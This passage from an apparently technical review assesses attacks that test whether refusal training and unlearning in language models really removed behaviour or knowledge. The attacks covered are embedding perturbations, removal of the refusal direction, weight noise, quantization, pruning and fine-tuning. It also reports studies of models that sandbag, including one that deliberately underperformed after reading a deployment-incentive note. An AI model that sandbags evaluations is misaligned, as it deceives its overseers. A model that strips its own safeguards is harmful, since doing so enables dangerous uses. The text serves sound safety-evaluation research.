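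The attack overcame refusal training in every model they tried, all open models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. In one test, they optimized a universal attack on 130 harmful requests and scored it on the other 390. It got past Llama 2's refusals on 93.6% of those 390 requests, compared with 88.8% for a model they had fine-tuned to comply. A reply counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so a useless reply could also count. A separate toxicity classifier rated replies from most of the attacked models as significantly more toxic, and the text was no less fluent than before.

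They also tried the attack on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 short-answer questions and gave the optimizer target openings that did not contain the answers. The table shows how many questions the model answered correctly with each approach.

| Model and method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt per question | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, no attack | 3.6% |
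| Unlearned model, best per-prompt attack | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, best universal attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 sampled replies per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack and sampling together | 38.2% |

The attacked model seems to have recovered nearly everything the original knew, but the scoring was generous. A question counted as answered if the correct word appeared in any attempt, and the best results also counted text decoded from intermediate layers, which gave the attacked model extra chances. The original model had only one attempt. Sampling 100 replies without any perturbation recovered almost as much as the universal attack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the knowledge had survived, but much weaker evidence that an embedding attack was needed to find it.

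Strengthening the attack from one added vector to twenty lowered the best universal score from 30.9% to 25.5% and the best per-prompt score from 25.5% to 20%. The loss rewards only the cooperative opening, and with more numbers to adjust, the optimizer can apparently produce that opening in ways that interfere with recall. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this pattern to overfitting. It makes a failed per-prompt attack hard to interpret, because the model may still have the knowledge and the perturbation may be preventing recall.

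They got similar results on TOFU, a dataset of facts about invented authors, with Llama 2 models that had learned the facts and then unlearned some of them. They scored answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. The score rose from 0.28 or 0.26, depending on the unlearning method, to at least 0.49. But word overlap is a loose measure of recall, because a sentence in the right form that names the wrong birthplace still earns most of the points.

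### Hidden-layer attacks

A perturbation deeper in the network acts on activations that already combine information from several tokens. Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al. used attacks on these activations as the inner loop of a training method. Casper et al. say they are not worried about an attacker with access to the activations. They wanted to prepare the model for unforeseen failures, and they judged the trained models by other attacks. Both papers are therefore more useful for designing a test than as a source of success rates.

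Both groups chose their layers by trial and error. Casper and colleagues settled on a relatively early layer in language models, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing four layers spaced evenly through the network, each with its own limit on the perturbation's size. In a test, four limits of 1 allow a larger disturbance than a single limit of 1, but the total size is harder to state because later layers receive both their own perturbation and the effects of earlier ones.

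The attacker's loss has to match the training being tested. For refusal training, Sheshadri and colleagues had the attacker raise the probability of a harmful reply and lower that of a refusal. For unlearning, the attacker lowered the model's error on text from the forget set. With representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), they put the perturbation immediately before the layer whose activations RMU scrambles. An attack there can try to change that layer's input, while a later attack has to repair the scrambled activations.

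Casper and colleagues also trained models on random perturbations of the same size as the optimized ones, a comparison that would be useful in a test too. If random perturbations bring the behavior back as often as optimized ones, the training was fragile to perturbations in general, and the direction of the attack explains little. They also measured perturbation size in units adjusted to each neuron's usual range, and found no clear difference from using ordinary length.

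### Forced answers

With enough control over a model's activations, a tester can make it output text it never learned. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much control this takes in small models, with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both the context and the target continuation were random tokens, so the model could not have learned the target in training. An optimizer perturbed the embedding vectors at the start of the context until the model produced the target exactly.

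One perturbed position was enough to dictate about 24 tokens in a 70-million-parameter model and about 128 in a model with 1.4 billion. These are the target lengths at which half the attempts succeeded. The results fit a simple rule:

t = κfa/n

Here t is the number of tokens the attack can force, a is the number of positions it controls, f is the fraction of each vector it can change, and n is the number of prompts on which the same perturbation must work, each with its own target. The constant κ depends on the model and was roughly proportional to the length of its activation vectors.

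Changing the input text can also force an output, but far less efficiently than perturbing activations. In the 70-million-parameter model, Fort had to replace about 12 tokens of the context to force a single random token, and about 33 to force four. One perturbed vector near the start of the context could still force about eight tokens of output after 2,000 tokens of unrelated text.

This is a serious objection to per-prompt tests of unlearning, since an optimizer with that much control can easily supply a date by itself. A target like "Sure, the answer is" helps because the loss then contains no date. A universal perturbation also helps because, under the rule, its control is divided among the prompts. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a perturbation shared by eight prompts can determine about 16 tokens for each.

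But universality alone is not enough, especially for a multiple-choice test. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so choosing 128 tokens takes about 2,000 bits. Answering a question with four options takes only 2 bits. If the rule held that far, one perturbed position could store the answers to about 1,000 questions. Fort tested the rule only up to eight prompts, and the real limit may be much lower, but the margin is large enough that a high score on the questions used to find the perturbation proves very little.

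The better test for memorization is to score the perturbation on questions the optimizer never saw, provided their answers don't also occur in the search set. Schwinn and colleagues ran this check on the Harry Potter model, searching on a quarter of the questions and scoring on the rest. The best universal attack reached 28.6% on the unseen questions, close to its 30.9% when they searched and scored on the same questions. If the perturbation had only encoded answers to the search questions, the score would have stayed near the unlearned model's 3.6%, apart from lucky guesses over many attempts.

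Even on unseen questions, a universal perturbation could raise the score of a model that has no knowledge of the subject. It might introduce a habit that helps on the whole test, such as preferring the longest option, or restore the ability to follow the answer format. A gain of a few points above guessing therefore needs a comparison with a model that never learned the subject.

### Adding or removing the refusal direction

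A fixed direction largely avoids the problem of forced answers, because it isn't optimized to make the model produce a target text. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector r, the refusal direction. They computed a candidate for each layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, and used separate instructions to pick the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

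Adding r to the activations in one layer moves a harmless request towards the harmful average:

x_new = x + r

To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and subtracted from every activation whatever part of it lay along r̂:

x_new = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

If r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the component of x along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removing it subtracts 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r̂. The amount subtracted varies with the activation, so no single ε describes the intervention. They applied it at every layer and position.

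Arditi and colleagues tested the method on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all now several generations old. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. The table gives the share of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that six of the models complied with. For this comparison, the researchers removed the direction by editing the weights, which is mathematically equivalent to removing it from the activations. The system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text.

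| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A tester who kept the default system prompt would have found Llama 2 70B fairly resistant to the intervention, which succeeded on most requests without the prompt. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the wording alone does not explain the difference between the two model families. The families may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

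The direction contains no instructions for doing anything harmful, so if a model gives a correct and detailed answer once the direction is removed, the details come from the model. This is expected after refusal training.

Later work suggests that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025. One group found families of directions that could each control refusal. Another separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. Averaging activations over harmful and harmless requests may mix the two directions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead groups prompts by whether the model refused them. This grouping tracks refusal more closely, but refused prompts are usually harmful too.

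*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, and found a different direction for each. Steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place. If a model keeps refusing after a tester removes one direction, the tester may therefore have missed a second one.

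### Latent adversarial training and the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs a model's activations during training, concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Such training might have been expected to spread refusal over many directions, so that removing one would matter less. The researchers compared three versions of the Llama 2 7B chat model: the standard model, one trained further under embedding perturbations, and one trained with LAT at the fourth layer. For each version, they took the differences in activations between 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors.

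In the LAT model, the first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with about 54% in the standard model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. Most of the difference came from the second direction, which explained about 20% in the LAT model and about 5% in the others.

Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction and sent each model 520 harmful requests. The LAT model still refused 16.92% of them, the standard model 20.38% and the embedding-trained model 38.08%. They conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to attacks that use its own refusal direction. The comparison with the embedding-trained model supports this, but the comparison with the standard model is less clear because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.71% to 20.13% for LAT and 16.91% to 23.85% for the standard model).

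The LAT model's direction was also the most effective one against all three models. The standard model's direction did less damage to the LAT model than the LAT model's own did. The refusal direction therefore has to come from the model under test. A tester who reuses one computed before safety training could mistake a change in the direction for an improvement in robustness. The study tested only one LAT model, with a single setting for LAT, so whether LAT concentrates refusal in other models is an open question.

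### Steering unlearned models

After unlearning, a tester can't simply remove a refusal direction, because the model may answer wrongly without refusing. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, looked for a direction that would remind the model of the forgotten subject. They took a question about Harry Potter and made copies with ordinary names in place of the ones from the books. The steering vector in a given layer is the activation for the real question Q minus the average over its N anonymized copies:

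S(Q) = A(Q) − (1/N) Σ A(Qₙ*)

The subtraction cancels most of what the questions have in common, such as their grammar, and leaves what is specific to the subject. The vector uses only the model's own response to the question, so the tester doesn't need to know the answer. The researchers added the vector back while the model generated the first token of its reply.

They tested this on the same unlearned Harry Potter model that Schwinn and colleagues used, with 62 questions and 2,000 sampled replies to each. Their metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here measures how well a word's frequency among the replies separates correct answers from wrong ones. A perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5. The original model scored 0.98 and the unlearned one 0.75, so the unlearned model already leaked information under plain sampling. Steering raised its score to 0.92.

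The method failed in two other settings. For nearly all of 40 questions about TOFU's invented authors, the correct answer appeared no more often than before. The other setting used ROME, which replaces one fact at a time with a false one. Steering moved the model away from the false answer but didn't bring back the true one.

Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of Harry Potter is easier to recover because the model has many associations between the character and his friends and school, whereas the TOFU model learned an invented author's birthplace from a single sentence. This is plausible, but their comparison can't confirm it because the model and the unlearning method varied along with the breadth of the subject. The Harry Potter model was based on Llama 2, the TOFU model on the smaller Phi-1.5 and the ROME model on GPT2-XL. The optimized embedding attack did raise scores on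 TOFU where steering didn't, so a failed steering test is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. However, that attack was tested on a different model and scored by word overlap, a looser measure.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compared unlearning methods more systematically. They applied five methods, including RMU, to three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and William Shakespeare as the subjects to forget, and then tried to recover the knowledge by steering and three other attacks. Only gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, brought the results of steering close to chance on all three models.

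Gradient ascent's result may come partly from general damage to the model, because the method raises the error on the forget set without any term to protect the model's other knowledge. Peleg and colleagues counted a run as verified if the model had nearly stopped reproducing the forgotten answers and kept at least 80% of its score on the retain set. Their check on verified runs covers only 26 or 27 of the 45 combinations of method, model and subject.

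They also looked for a way to detect surviving knowledge without an attack. They reasoned that the difference vectors for many questions about a subject should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. In ten models that had not been through unlearning, their best measures of scatter separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors every time. But because Harry Potter is a famous name and the invented authors are unknown, these measures might detect that a model recognizes a name, whether or not it can still produce the facts.

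The results after unlearning strengthen that doubt. Gradient ascent reduced one Llama 3 model's overlap with the forgotten answers to zero but left two of the measures of scatter almost unchanged. Under Peleg and colleagues' interpretation, the knowledge is still there but steering fails to reach it. The model may instead still recognize the name but have lost the facts. Across 44 or 45 runs, steering tended to recover more when the vectors were more scattered by one measure (a rank correlation of 0.48), although scatter was supposed to indicate ignorance. Peleg and colleagues suggest that a scattered representation gives steering more directions to use, but they haven't tested this.

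## Tests that change the weights

In a weight attack, the tester changes a model's parameters and then prompts the model as usual. Changing the weights can add knowledge to a model as well as uncover knowledge already there. If the missing behavior returns, it is therefore weaker evidence that training failed to remove it when the change carries more information about that behavior. Random noise carries almost no such information, while fine-tuning on worked answers carries a lot.

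### Random noise

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers to the weights of models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below their ability in an evaluation. Most of these models sandbagged because their prompt told them to answer incorrectly. Each weight received its own random number from a bell curve centered on zero. The curve's standard deviation σ rose from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and the researchers ran the whole sweep five times with fresh noise. They summarized the outcome as an improvement ratio:

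φ = m/b

Here b is the model's score without noise and m is its best score at any noise level. If a model is already doing its best, noise should only lower its score. In a sandbagging model, some draws of the noise may damage whatever produces the wrong answers while leaving much of the model's knowledge usable.

Noise significantly raised the sandbagging models' scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark that the paper counts (its table lists 18). Their ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.29, compared with 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models answering normally. A single sweep was often enough to show the difference, since 61% to 100% of sweeps, depending on the model, gave a higher ratio than the same model ever reached on that benchmark when answering normally.

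No single noise level (σ) worked best in every case. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best σ for Llama-3-8B was three times the best σ for Mistral-7B, so a tester has to try the whole range of noise levels on each new model. Drawing more noise samples at the best level, up to 100, kept improving the scores, but the rate of improvement varied between combinations of model and test.

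Recovery after random noise is strong evidence that the knowledge was already there, because whoever draws the noise doesn't consult the answers. Let W be the weights, ε the noise and A the answers to the test. Then

I(A; W + ε) ≤ I(A; W)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Adding independent noise can destroy information about the answers but can't create it. This fits Deeb and Roger's standard for removal: if the weights would have been the same had Juan Carlos become king in 1976, the noised weights would have been just as likely to produce 1975 either way.

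The inequality covers a single draw, but the researchers kept the best of about 500, and choosing the best one uses the answers. A model that guesses at random on 100 four-option questions averages 25 correct, but the best of 500 independent runs would get about 38, or 1.5 times the average. On the 1,273 questions in WMDP-Bio, the best run would reach only about 29%. To rule out gains that come only from this selection, a tester can pick the best draw on some of the questions and score it on the others.

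Noise can also raise a score that starts below chance. On grade-school science questions, it raised a Phi-3 model's score by a factor of 10.29. Since no score can exceed 100%, the model scored at most 9.7% without noise, far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Merely stopping the model from avoiding correct answers would have raised its score considerably, though a model that scores so far below chance must know many of the answers in order to avoid them. An unlearned model usually scores close to chance, where a rise can't be explained this way.

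Prompted sandbagging is also an easy case, because nobody has tried to remove anything from the ordinary model's weights. Two other models in the study had been fine-tuned to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, noise raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fivefold, and the other's score on WMDP questions about threefold. Noise improved the scores almost not at all when the prompt contained the password.

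The most realistic case involved Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. It was prompted to do its best, but it found a note in the evaluation files that said developers would not deploy a model that did too well at arithmetic. It solved 66.6% of 30 GSM8K problems. Two copies with noise added to their weights solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note's incentives. The problem set is small, and these were the best copies from a sweep. But in a control where the note described a penalty for poor performance, the best noise improved the score by only 7.5%, compared with 51.5% in the sandbagging case.

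If the score doesn't rise, the tester learns much less. Noise affects every part of the network, so it raises the score only when the suppression is more fragile than the ability. Tice and colleagues say the signal may be weaker on harder tasks, where the ability could be more fragile, and they leave tests on software engineering to future work. They also didn't try the method on unlearned models. In an unlearned model that blocked each date in a different place, a random draw of noise might remove a few blocks but damage the recall of other dates.

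### Reduced precision

Storing each weight with fewer bits makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. This is called quantization, and people do it routinely, without any thought of attacking the model. With N bits per weight, a simple version rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. At 4 bits, the step is 25, so a weight of 30 becomes 25. If unlearning had moved that weight to 31, it would still become 25, so rounding would erase the change. At 8 bits, the step is about 1.56. The original weight becomes 29.7 and the unlearned one 31.25, so the two weights remain different.

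Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding an unlearned model's weights can restore much of the knowledge it was trained to forget. They fine-tuned models on the Harry Potter novels or on BBC news articles, then made them unlearn the novels or some of the articles. Their methods combined gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid, with various ways to protect performance on the retain set. Models unlearned with such protection kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, which rose to 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

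The table shows how closely several models' continuations of passages from the novels matched the actual text, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The retrained model is a control that the researchers fine-tuned without the forget set. GDR and KLR are two forms of protection. GDR trains on the retain set directly, and KLR keeps the model's predictions on that set close to the original model's.

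| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained control | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The control makes this result convincing. Rounding slightly lowered the score of a model that had not trained on the novels, so rounding doesn't produce the text by itself. Simple rounding is also a fixed calculation on the weights, so it adds no information about the books. More elaborate methods use general text to choose how to round, and two of them gave similar results on the news articles.

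The averages of 21% and 83% are harder to interpret than the table, because a model can score above zero without having seen the forget set. On questions about the news articles, the 4-bit control, which was not fine-tuned on them, scored 36.0, about two-thirds of the 4-bit original's 54.4. A model that hasn't seen the articles scores much lower on verbatim copying. For gradient ascent with KLR, 4-bit rounding recovered about 86% of the difference between the control and the original, all at 4 bits.

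Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to small weight changes. Unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less to avoid damaging the model, while Llama-3-8B's pretraining used 3 × 10⁻⁴. Most weights therefore stay within the same rounding interval, and the 4-bit unlearned model ends up close to the 4-bit original. This probably explains much of the effect, but a change smaller than half a step can still matter if the weight starts near a boundary. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, a change of 1 in the example moves about 4% of them across a boundary at 4 bits and 64% at 8 bits. These weights jump by a full step, so rounding distorts the unlearning update without completely deleting it.

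Gradient ascent without protection for the retain set scored zero at every precision, but it also scored zero on the retain set at full precision, so the model was useless. The researchers improved resistance to rounding by making larger updates to selected parts of the network. In one case, this lowered the 4-bit verbatim score from 17.9 to 0 but also lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

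Quantization matters even when the aim was only to suppress text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering work up to mid-2026, says that suppressing a model's output is a sufficient defense for copyrighted material because the expected adversary can only send prompts. That is reasonable for a model behind an online service, but if the developer releases the weights, a user who quantizes the model to fit on a laptop could restore the text by accident.

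### Pruning

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Che and colleagues used a standard method that ranks weights by combining their size with the size of the activations they act on, then removed the lowest 15%. Engineers do something similar to reduce the compute needed to run a model. The activations came from biology questions, so the ranking uses some information about the subject, but the method doesn't look for weights whose removal improves the answers.

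Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used a more targeted method. They measured how much each neuron mattered for the forget set and for MMLU, then pruned the neurons whose importance was specific to the forget set. They tested three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model that scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. One was a published version unlearned with random misdirection (RMU). They trained the other two themselves, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of refusal training that rewards a refusal over the hazardous answer.

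Pruning only 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score from 29.9% to 54.0%. The DPO model rose from 27.9% to 50.4% after losing 2.4% of its weights, and the NPO model from 29.5% to 40.4% after losing 2.0%. All three models' MMLU scores changed by no more than about two points, so the pruning's effect was fairly specific.

The 24-point gain for RMU is good evidence that the knowledge remained in the weights, but weaker evidence than a gain from random noise or simple rounding. The choice of which weights to delete can carry information, and a model with billions of weights allows enough choices to encode the answers to an entire test. Pruning by importance score doesn't search for such an encoding, however, and it leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

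### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on text from another subject changes the weights in a way that has little or nothing to do with the missing knowledge. Che and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues both used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Łucki and colleagues describe its overlap with hazardous knowledge as minimal, so a large recovery in the score would be hard to explain as new learning. If the score stays low, the fine-tuning may have failed to undo the suppression.

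In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues show how much it can matter whether the retraining text is related to the unlearned text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on strings of common first names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn strings of men's names until it never produced that pair. They then retrained the model on various texts in which "Mark" never followed "Anthony" and checked whether the pair returned.

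| Text used for retraining | Pair returned |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |

Even training on gibberish restored a little of the knowledge, as one would expect if almost any disturbance can weaken the suppression. But a tester who tried only gibberish would have seen 9% recovery in a model that could recover completely, so unrelated text is a poor test of whether knowledge is gone.

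The toy model also suggests why related text works so well. Most unlearning methods lower the probability of each token in the forget set given the tokens before it. They don't directly break the association between one token and the next. As the researchers retrained the model to produce "Anthony", its error on "Mark" fell too, although "Mark" was not in the retraining text. The effect depended on how strongly the original training had tied the names together:

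| Repetitions of the pair in the original data | After 7 retraining steps | After 12 steps | After 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 8% | 48% | 100% |

By this measure, a fact that appeared once would look forgotten and a fact that appeared seven times would look suppressed, even though both models went through the same kind of unlearning. A fact with little connection to the retraining text may need longer retraining or different examples.

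### A handful of related examples

The forget set contains directly relevant material, while the retain set usually covers neighboring subjects, such as ordinary biology when the model has unlearned hazardous biology. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on small samples from each set. The table gives the models' WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers calculated these by taking the answer letter with the highest probability, even if the model would have refused to reply.

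| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| 5 forget-set samples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples recovered about 94% of what RMU had removed. Ten retain-set samples worked almost as well, and on the NPO model they worked better than the five forget-set samples. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples lowered the models' MMLU scores by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models regained their full WMDP-Bio scores.

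The refusal-trained model recovered less than the RMU model under both tests, even though unlearning is supposed to offer more than refusal training. NPO held up best, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also reduced general ability more than RMU did, lowering MMLU from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by one point. The comparison uses one model per method, all trained from the same starting model, so the ranking may not hold for other implementations.

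Che and colleagues ran a broader test, with nine fine-tuning attacks on each of their eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A single gradient step on ordinary biology text raised the WMDP-Bio score by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. The best tampering attack on each method raised the score to between 57% and 71% for seven of them, close to the 70% the model scored before unlearning. Tamper-resistant training reached 36%, but models trained this way had lost much of their general ability and often struggled to write fluently.

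Che and colleagues write that every fine-tuning run took at most 16 steps and used no more than 128 examples, but their appendix lists runs of 25 and 50 steps with 400 examples. This discrepancy makes the claim that 16 steps always suffice less certain, but it doesn't affect the single-step result. Either way, the fine-tuning attacks needed little computation. The paper lists 1 to 16 forward passes through the model for fine-tuning, compared with 5,120 to 25,600 for a leading gradient-guided prompt attack.

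The gain from a single training step of this kind is hard to attribute to the model learning biology from the text, because the text did not come from the hazardous set and the model trained on it only once. But text on related topics can contain useful facts, so we can't tell from the size of the gain alone how much the model relearned.

Hu and colleagues kept the answers out of their retraining data to make relearning harder. In one test, they retrained a model that had unlearned Harry Potter on text with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, then checked whether it could supply her name. In another, they retrained a model on facts about invented authors but left out one book by each author, then asked for its title. Both attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, but less often after longer unlearning. Success on the invented authors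 also fell when retraining ran past 40 steps, so more fine-tuning can make this test less sensitive.

They also tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge by retraining them on general background from public articles. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 rate the models' written replies from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining. The ratings measured relevance and quality more than factual accuracy. Some replies from the unlearned models were barely readable, so part of the gain may reflect recovered fluency.

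The form of the test also affected Hu and colleagues' results for RMU. Retraining easily restored the model's multiple-choice score, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences about the forgotten subject well. Similarly, Łucki and colleagues' prompt attack on RMU often recovered the correct option letter but didn't enable the model to hold a conversation. A high multiple-choice score therefore shows that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but not that it can explain them.

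Shankar and colleagues reviewed three main families of unlearning methods and conclude that none achieves true forgetting, which they define as matching a model retrained without the forget set. This standard is stricter than surviving these fine-tuning tests, because a model could differ slightly from a retrained one and still give an attacker nothing useful.

### Models with a known hidden ability

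For most unlearned models, nobody knows exactly what remains in the weights, so when a test recovers nothing, it is hard to tell whether it missed something. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how close their scores came to the score with it.

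On coding and math problems, one good worked answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorize.

Unlocking one subject could also unlock others. Training on worked answers in one branch of math restored performance in the others, and training on code could restore a model's math when the researchers had locked both. This worked even when each subject had its own password, but less well when the examples came from a subject that had never been locked. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened a shared tendency to perform badly, much as examples of some dates could restore others in a model where one component blocked them all.

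When fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but stayed below their ceiling, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that when Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score in such a test could be due to poor demonstrations.

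Fine-tuning on good examples can also fail if the model can't imitate them. In a task of explaining bugs in code, fine-tuning on high-quality reference explanations left performance far below the ceiling, while fine-tuning on samples from the model's unlocked version brought it very close. The model had learned to write good explanations through a different kind of training, so the references probably described the bugs in a way that was hard for it to reproduce. Someone testing a real model doesn't have samples from an unlocked version.

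When good examples aren't available, a tester can sometimes train the model on its own correct answers. In expert iteration, the model attempts many problems, software keeps the correct attempts, and the model trains on those before trying again. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding, where the locked model occasionally produced a correct answer. On math, recovery was poor for the locked models that imitated the very weak Pythia-1B, because they rarely produced a correct answer to train on. This kind of test could therefore miss an ability that a model completely avoids using.

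The locks may be unusually easy to break, since Greenblatt and colleagues added most of them by fine-tuning. To check this, they trained small models from scratch on a toy task with the lock already in the data. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples but still worked. None of the models had training designed to resist fine-tuning, and their locks followed simple rules. The usual trigger was a password, but models that responded to the format of the prompt instead gave similar results. Tice and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that fine-tuning also works on hidden abilities with more robust protection than a simple password. They are less confident about sandbagging that arises naturally during training, because fine-tuning may change too little of the network to remove it.

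### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune it. Developers have not always tested for this before release. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include model tampering, although Meta planned to release the weights of both.

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers used a method they call malicious fine-tuning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, giving it access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve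 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking problems, in an environment where it could write and run code.

The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, a system for grading dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

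Unlike tests that use a single gradient step or five samples, this test was meant to measure how dangerous the model could become. It counted an ability whether it was already in the weights, came from the new training or depended on the browser, so a strong result would not have shown that earlier safety training had failed to remove that ability. But this measurement is more relevant to deciding whether to release the weights, because an attacker can also use new training and tools.

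The result also depends on the quality of the attempt. OpenAI's researchers had expertise and resources that most attackers lack, so their test was demanding. But it found only the highest capability that one team reached with the methods it had, and the true maximum could be higher. Greenblatt and colleagues' failures show that training can miss even an ability that is certainly present, because the examples may be too weak or reinforcement learning may never come across a correct answer. Later attackers can also return to the same model with better training data and methods, because a developer can't recall published weights.

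## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

A correct answer after an attack can come from the model's original training or from the attack itself. A test of unlearning has to distinguish the two, because an answer that the attack supplied is not evidence of what the unlearning left behind. OpenAI's worst-case test did not need to make this distinction, since an attacker can use knowledge from either source.

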